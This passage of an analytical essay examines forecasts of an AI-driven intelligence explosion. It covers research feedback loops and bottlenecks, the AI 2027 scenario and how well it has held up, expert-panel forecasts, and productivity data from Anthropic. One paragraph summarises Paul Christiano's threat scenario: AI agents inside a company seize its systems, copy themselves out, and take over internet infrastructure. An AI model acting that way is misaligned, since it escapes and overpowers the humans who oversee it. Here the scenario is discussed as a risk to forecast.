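The example may also be too slow because Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, as though replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions made no immediate difference. Eth and Davidson guess that the extra labour would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If it started at one month, the tenfold speed-up would take less than four months. The equation can't be used to estimate this initial jump, because with λ at 1.40 it implies a speed-up that nobody proposes, with research becoming about 110,000 times as fast when 5,000 researchers become 20 million.

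The example also assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else limits the acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Several other obstacles could stop the acceleration much sooner.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many. Whether this limit stops the acceleration depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments, but if it is below 1, that fixed supply eventually limits how fast research can go.

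Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, an infinite number of researchers on the same chips would only double the effective research effort. If it is 1, a hundredfold increase in researchers would raise that effort tenfold. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, that λ is greater than β. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

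Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, compute was replacing people, and the elasticity is 2.58. But models were also growing, so an experiment close to the size of the best model was becoming more expensive. When they assumed that research depends on the number of such experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

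The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed it always equalled a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the second elasticity estimate could be badly wrong.

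Experiments may have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can be enough. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments does not remove the ceiling. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it. They could also turn to work that needs few large experiments, such as finding better ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. Of all the obstacles, the need for larger experiments seems the most capable of stopping a software-only explosion altogether.

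### Tasks that resist automation

The basic equation assumes that AI does all the research work. If people still do a tenth of it, research can go at most ten times as fast. This limit rises if automation continues, to 20 times when the human share falls to a twentieth and 40 times when it falls to a fortieth. Progress can therefore accelerate even if people always do some of the work, provided their share shrinks quickly enough.

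Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study this more generally in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which includes feedback loops through both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that fast enough automation in both areas could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated. There are no data yet on which research tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

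A loop can also run out of the problems that AI is good at. In an example similar to one from Cunningham and colleagues, half the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Making the first process infinitely efficient would only halve the total compute. Similarly, if a program uses a chip at 50% of its potential, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because of such limits. They also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. A spurt could look just like the start of an explosion, and a forecaster who extrapolated it would overestimate later progress.

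### The time each round takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement required training a new model, AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting, however fast they thought.

Instead of waiting for a long training run, developers can improve an existing model with further training or give it better tools. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer uses a factor of three to finish sooner, cutting a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, although they allow that every alternative to long runs might fail.

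Ord's proof divides progress into separate rounds, each with its own length and gain. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of all future rounds add up to a finite total and the gains accumulate without limit. Any fixed minimum length per round rules this out, because the total length would then be infinite. Even rounds that shrink towards zero may shrink too slowly. If the first round lasts 3 months and later ones last a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, their total length still grows without limit. But if the fractions are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, all the rounds together take just under five months.

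Ord's result is no reason to expect a manageable pace. The size of the gains in each round barely affects whether improvement becomes infinite, but it greatly affects how much software improves short of that. Suppose every round takes three months, and software improves 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second, 8-fold in the third and so on. The improvement never becomes infinite, but after two years the software is about 69 billion times as good as at the start.

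Ord finds it plausible that each round would bring a similar percentage improvement and that rounds would eventually stop getting shorter. In that case, growth would accelerate as machines took over from people, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off as software approached some limit. An exponential forecast would be wrong during the acceleration and could fit well again afterwards, but at a rate nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend. Ord also warns that although an *r* above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion, it can't show whether the acceleration will last.

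### The loop before full automation

No company has fully automated its research, so the strength of today's loop also depends on how much current AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms

The first of these is *r*, except that research effort here includes compute as well as people. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power. The last is about 4.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, a rate implied by how scores have risen with training compute. With these values, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

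One round of the loop shows where that threshold comes from. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles and the best model gains 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the next doubling takes about twice as much work. If each point makes researchers 15% more productive, they become nearly 90% more productive overall, which is almost enough to complete the next doubling in the same time as the last. The exact threshold is slightly above 15%. At 9% a point, they become less than 50% more productive, and the next doubling takes about a third longer than the last.

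The 9% is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the period since early 2025, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude makes them four times as productive. Compounded over 15 points, about a year of progress at the recent pace, a gain of 15% per point multiplies research productivity by 8.1, while a gain of 9% per point multiplies it by 3.6.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimate their gains, and people are only one of the inputs to research. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as in one estimate they cite for training models, making people four times as productive would raise total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per index point. But the rate could have risen recently. If the engineers' productivity had doubled over just the last four index points, the gain would be 19% per point,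 which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than threefold a year to tenfold. At tenfold, the return to research would be about twice as high and the threshold would fall to about 7%. At 2.5-fold, the threshold would rise to 18%. If *r* were at the top of Ho and Whitfill's central range, 9% a point would already slightly exceed the threshold, although they count research inputs differently. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

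Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate AI's contribution that doesn't rely on engineers' own sense of their productivity. Older studies imply that one more index point has about the same effect as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. Each point would therefore add 15% to 30% to research effort if running AI made up all of research spending, and 1.5% to 3% if it made up a tenth. To reach the threshold this way, running AI would have to account for at least half of research spending, and perhaps all of it. Companies don't publish that share, but OpenAI's figure implies that coding took up no more than 1% of its research compute at the start of the six months, since a larger share could not have grown 100-fold.

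These calculations leave out a financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, which are used to make better models. At 9% a point, the software loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs. In a version of the model that includes the financial loop, making up the missing 0.4 would require each index point to bring in about 6% more money for compute. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the index rose by about 15 points a year, so revenue grew by about 7% a point. Some of that growth came from customers adopting existing models, so the effect of capability is smaller. Still, the two loops together could be much closer to the threshold than the software loop alone, though any acceleration would have to wait for chips and data centres to be built.

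### When a steady extrapolation would be wrong

A loop below the threshold still amplifies growth that comes from outside it. At a strength of 0.6, growth in people and compute produces better AI, which adds 0.6 times the original effect, then 0.36 times, and so on. The total is 2.5 times the effect of people and compute alone. If the loop's strength rose to 0.8, still below the threshold, the total would be five times that effect, and the growth rate of AI software would eventually double.

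Until AI research is fully automated, a steady extrapolation is about right if outside inputs keep growing at their recent rate and the feedback loop stays equally strong. It is too low if the loop strengthens while the inputs keep growing, and too high if input growth slows and the loop does not strengthen enough to compensate.

After full automation, with compute fixed, the outcome depends on *r*. The table shows how much software would improve if the first doubling took 4.5 months, λ were 1 and no other bottleneck appeared:

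| *r* | Length of each doubling | Improvement after 1 year | Improvement after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice the last | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5-fold | 22-fold |
| 1 | the same | 6-fold | 256-fold |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 8-fold | about 235,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 10-fold | infinite in month 25 |

For the first year, the steady forecast in the middle row is within a factor of two of all the others. It would stay within about a factor of two for three years only if *r* were between roughly 0.95 and 1.05. Even the narrowest of Ho and Whitfill's intervals runs from 0.7 to 2.1. Steady growth over several years is therefore unlikely, unless something outside the model holds the pace constant, such as regulation or a minimum time per round.

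The table leaves out the initial jump from a much larger workforce. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes one month and *r* is only 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. For almost three and a half years, it would stay ahead of software that doubled steadily every 4.5 months. Over that period, the size of the jump could matter more than whether *r* is above or below 1.

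## AI 2027 and the expert panels, checked against events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, by about the end of 2027. *AI 2027* assumed that progress would speed up, while expert panels predicted that AI would improve more slowly than it recently had. So far *AI 2027* has been more accurate than the panels, but events have mostly tested the part of the scenario before the intelligence explosion, where a steady trend and an accelerating one look much the same.

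### How the scenario gets to 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and used to work at OpenAI, wrote a similar scenario in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. Nardo (2026) judges in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario's technical forecasts held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't.

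*AI 2027* also came with a numerical model. One version started from METR's time horizons at 80% success and extrapolated them to the point where AI could replace human programmers. It used a recent doubling time, assumed that each doubling would be shorter than the last, and applied a multiplier for AI's help with research.

A simplified calculation shows how much each part contributes. Suppose the 80% horizon was 15 minutes in April 2025, about METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the next doubling took 4.5 months. Suppose also that AI can replace programmers when the horizon reaches a year of work, or 2,000 hours.

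| What the forecaster assumes | Horizon in April 2027 | Horizon reaches a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 10 hours | February 2030 |
| Steady doubling, with AI help making all progress 50% faster | 64 hours | mid-2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 38 hours | January 2028 |
| Shrinking doublings and AI help together | about five years of work | February 2027 |

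(These are round numbers. The team's own simulations drew each input from a range and gave roughly as much weight to steady doubling as to shrinking doublings.)

Plain extrapolation therefore puts the milestone in 2030, and the other two assumptions together bring it forward by three years. Neither assumption alone brings it forward that far. AI help alone multiplies the 2027 horizon by about 6 and shrinking doublings alone by about 4, but together they multiply it by nearly 1,000. The combined effect is so large because the shrinking-doublings curve reaches infinity at month 45, and AI help fits 36 months of progress into the first 24, reaching a point where the curve is already very steep.

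The choice of a year of work is a guess. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

Automating programming is also only the start of the scenario's intelligence explosion. In the scenario, AI help makes algorithms improve about four times as fast in March 2027 and about 50 times as fast by September. These figures come from the team's estimates of how much an automated workforce could speed up research, not from a measured trend, so the last nine months depend almost entirely on the feedback loop.

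### A curve that hardly needed its data

In June 2025 a blogger and physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Titotal objected mainly to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity at nearly the same date wherever it starts.

The simplified calculation has the same weakness. If the horizon in April 2025 had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, AI would have been 60 times further from replacing programmers. Yet if each doubling takes less time than the last, the year-of-work milestone would arrive only about five months later, even with no help from AI, compared with more than two years later under steady doubling. The assumption that doubling times shrink therefore largely determines the forecast date before any measurements are considered.

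titotal also argued that a handful of data points can't distinguish between the many curves that fit them, and noticed that a graph the team had shared didn't match its model. The team accepted the point about the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, say that it contained an error, and the mistake matters for judging the forecast. They find that the 80% horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

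The team defends the curve's shape by appealing to the definition of a time horizon. If an AI system can do everything that skilled people can, however long the task, its horizon has no upper limit. Steady doubling never reaches an unlimited horizon, so at some point the doublings have to come faster. This is a fair argument that growth must speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that the speed-up had begun by 2025 or that each doubling would take a tenth less time than the last, and those two assumptions determine the forecast date.

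After correcting the original code, the team released a new model at the end of December 2025. The old model's forecast for superhuman coding was December 2028. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had instead expected it in 2030 because he suspected the model had undiscovered faults. He now thinks his date looks more accurate than the model's.

### Grading the first year

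In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They scored each numerical prediction by how fast progress had been relative to the forecast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They graded most of the qualitative predictions as on pace.

The overall figure depends on how very different results are combined. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

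If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the intelligence explosion it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. This was still a radical forecast, since progress a third slower than the scenario's would delay the explosion by only a year or two.

By August 2026, with more data, the team had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The measure of how much AI was speeding up AI software research remained far behind the others. Much of that gap arose because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the period. Still, this measure was the one in the spreadsheet most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Revenue and benchmark scores could have stayed close to the predicted pace for another year without showing that AI research had begun to accelerate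 itself.

The scenario's errors were clearer outside technology. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring compute for them. The AI Futures Project thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario's biggest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the team suspects it chose a poor survey to measure that.

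### The dates move later, then earlier

*Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have happened, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. People who treated the title as the team's central forecast were therefore judging the scenario by a date that its lead author thought a little early.

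The forecast dates kept moving later for the rest of 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo now said "around 2030", and that the revised model put superintelligence in 2034. After that, the dates began moving earlier. The table gives the medians for an automated coder, which the team defines as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

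| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the change in April came from METR's newer data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to repeated claims by AI company researchers that automated research was coming soon. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies believed this, that would be good evidence against it.

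For August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that doesn't need anyone to say which time horizon is long enough. It starts from coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months until automated coding = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)]

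Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which a company would no longer need its engineers, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo used *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift differ widely, and the forecast date depends on which one is used. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, while a METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, a result METR thought was biased downwards. Using 4 in the formula moves the date to September 2027, and using 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030.

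Forecasts from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three forecasts. The AI Futures Project admits that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already thought.

### November 2026

Less than three months later, the team changed its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. The update puts this measure, previously the furthest behind schedule, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

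All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of reaching this by the end of 2028, and Lifland by around 2030. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

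They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

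The straight-line forecast in the first row is the most interesting because it assumes no further acceleration. In 2025 the team reached 2027 only by assuming that doubling times would shrink and that AI would help speed up progress. Plain extrapolation would then have put even automated coding around 2030. Eighteen months later, assuming only that the newest rate will last also gives 2027. This is a strong example of how a steady trend can be enough to produce an extreme forecast, if the rate is right.

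That condition is quite uncertain. The faster pace covers about a year at one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the true speed-up were 1.3-fold and AI still accounted for 80% of it, the part caused by AI would be only about 1.2-fold. That would have surprised hardly anyone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

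The faster pace could also include a jump that won't recur. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and a slope 1.63 times as steep from then on. That fits the points quite well, though with so few points, many other lines would too. A forecaster who treats the jump as part of the slope will assume that similar gains continue.

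The February 2027 result needs even more care because it uses only the runs that match a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, and the other versions had given it even less, so the forecast comes from a small and unusual part of the model's range of outcomes. If the model was wrong because it left something out, even these runs may match the present for the wrong reasons. The team looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion. When the team also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast became later.

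Most of these methods rely on information about Anthropic, so they aren't independent of one another. Under all of them, a superhuman researcher could arrive within two years, but they don't establish that it will arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

### Why Patel and Christiano changed their minds

Three days after the update, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of view. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. He cites METR's findings and the companies' own figures, but his main argument is an analogy with mathematics.

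In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Ord objects that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, because mathematicians mostly want understanding, while AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one understands why.

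He illustrates this with the transformer. A researcher friend of his argues that people could have invented it two years sooner, because important parts were already known. A very persistent system that knew every neighbouring field might have put them together earlier.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI lacks the originality for research, but a weaker one to the concern that ideas in AI research take a lot of computing to test. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing, but finding out whether a change to a training method works at full size may take a large share of a company's chips. Models produced hundreds of mathematical results quickly partly because each attempt needed little computing. If AI experiments continue to need much more, AI research will speed up less than mathematics did, even if AI's ideas are equally good in both fields.

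Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, went further than Patel. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. Three years earlier, he told Patel that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, had a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The two milestones differ, but he clearly now expects very powerful AI much sooner than he did then.

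Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario behind the estimate. Once a company has automated its research, a group of AI agents inside it gains control of the company's systems and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be extremely hard for people to compete with or control. If he is right, the need for slow practice in the outside world would not hold such a system back for long.

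He also worries that China could steal the AI halfway through an intelligence explosion, which would leave the American companies unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that he gives even odds of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. These concerns support his proposal to pause algorithmic progress more than they support an early date. He stresses that the timing is highly uncertain, and he estimates that the year is more likely to pass without such a system.

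Not everyone moved so far. In late November Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects a much slower transition. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on a large online store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. They agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that either one justified a serious plan.

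### Forecasters who expected less than the trend

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament that brought together experts in AI and other fields with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal performances.

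Both groups underestimated AI progress across the tournament's four AI benchmark questions. The superforecasters gave an average probability of under 10% to what actually happened, and the experts gave about 25%. The superforecasters underestimated progress more, despite having the best general forecasting record. The outcome they gave a 2.3% chance could have been bad luck on its own, but that is a less likely explanation for the results on all four questions.

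The Institute's later panel, LEAP, had seen those results. Its median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3.1 hours by May. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. From there, doubling every seven months gives about two hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months gives nearly seven. The panel's figure is roughly halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with expecting the faster growth since 2024 to slow somewhat.

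Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, recognised this habit in his own forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and that he often settled halfway. Gardner's damped trend would have given similar forecasts for a short and uneven record. The method was reasonable, but the faster trend did last, so those forecasts were too low. His six-hour forecast for the 80% horizon was nearer to the full trend and still looks about right.

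He did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. His forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 was higher than most, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the average, but models reached 53% a year before that.

Some of this error came from how Todd read the scores. He says he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who extends low scores in a straight line will miss the rapid climb through the middle of the score range, even if they expect no slowdown in the models.

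The panels also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue: in its scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

AI researchers did no better than the panels at forecasting AI's progress on the hardest mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 of them, all with papers at leading conferences, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, though formally validating it could take years. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

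A forecast that extrapolates trends can still be too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute human-level AI might need and when developers could afford it, and her central dates fell in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, judges this about twenty years too late. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but underestimating algorithmic progress was enough to put the forecast far off. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, largely on the evidence of one older image-recognition task, and later data suggested 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at the lower rate and a little over six at the higher rate.

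### Forecasts that were too fast

Some predictions were too high. *AI 2027* overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and so did forecasters in a separate survey, who expected 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. The same people could underestimate progress on one coding test and overestimate it on another.

In 2025 Greenblatt thought there were good arguments for a sudden jump in programming ability, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning and completed much larger training runs. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) says that such a jump might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Companies did both things, as he expected, but the horizon's doubling time fell only from 185 days the year before to about 135. A forecaster can know that an input will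 grow quickly without knowing how large the effect will be.

Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that a result they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

The expert panels underestimated how well models would do on tests, but they were about right that the economy would look much the same. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Forecasts of superhuman test scores and mostly normal economic statistics in 2027 could therefore both be right.

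### What benchmark results can test

A few years of results are enough to count against some forecasts. The panel medians for mathematics are no longer defensible, and a four-month doubling time for the horizon has clearly fit the results better than a seven-month one. A forecaster whose answers to most AI questions were too low for four years should probably raise the next one, and the same evidence is a reason to consider what *AI 2027* predicts about near-term capability.

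Benchmarks are much less able to show whether growth is accelerating. In the simplified version of the 2025 model, without AI help, steady doubling takes the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 51 minutes by the end of 2025. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches 54 minutes. No evaluation can detect a three-minute difference. By the end of 2026 the two curves give about 5 and 12 hours, but that gap is still much smaller than the thirteenfold range around METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. The curves become easy to tell apart only when the date they disagree about is close, and by then the tests no longer have tasks that are long enough.

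Comparing the actual horizon with these curves doesn't settle it either. The horizon had reached 3.1 hours by May 2026, compared with about 1.9 and 2.4 hours on the two curves. But part of that lead may come from METR's enlarged task set, on which GPT-5's horizon was also longer.

The later part of the scenario is untested. Coding scores and revenue in 2025 and 2026 depend on models that people built, mostly using human research, so they are weak evidence of whether research would go 50 times as fast without human researchers. Similarly, world population stayed ahead of the 1960 formula for decades, and people could not tell from this that the mechanism behind the formula had already stopped working.

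A quiet 2027 would not be decisive in the other direction. Suppose someone starts out finding Christiano's one in three and a sceptic's 5% equally credible. If the year passes without such a system, their confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall from 50% to 41%. If the system does appear, their confidence should rise to 87%. *AI #194*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, makes the same point. It advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a mostly normal world in 2029, and compares the forecasters to someone who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were sure he would lose.

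This is risky because a forecaster who always keeps some probability on later dates can never be plainly wrong. The AI Futures Project reduces the risk by publishing its medians and their changes, so readers can score the whole series. Policy makes scoring harder because the project's forecasts since August assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, or at least without a large deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies impose one, the dates will pass and nobody will learn whether the forecasts were right. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more and more to how AI turns out, and this group's record is weakest in those areas.

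## Measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests of released models show how capable AI has become, but not how much AI itself contributed to the improvement. The companies have better evidence, including records of who wrote which code, how research tasks went and how unreleased models score. In 2026 Anthropic published some of its records and let METR examine many more. AI has probably pushed Anthropic's progress above its earlier trend, though outsiders can't check by how much.

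### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's June essay, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

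Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. An engineer who used to spend a tenth of the day typing code would become at most 11% faster if Claude did all the typing. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise, which looks more informative, "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Thomas Kwa, of METR, has modelled what an eightfold rise in code would imply about researchers' productivity. Much depends on whether the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needs as much planning and discussion as before. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of code. For output to rise eightfold on these assumptions, coding must have taken at least seven eighths of the job. It seems more likely that engineers now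 write a lot of code that used not to be worth the time. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.)

In one example from Anthropic, Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April, making one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, because nobody would have done the work otherwise.

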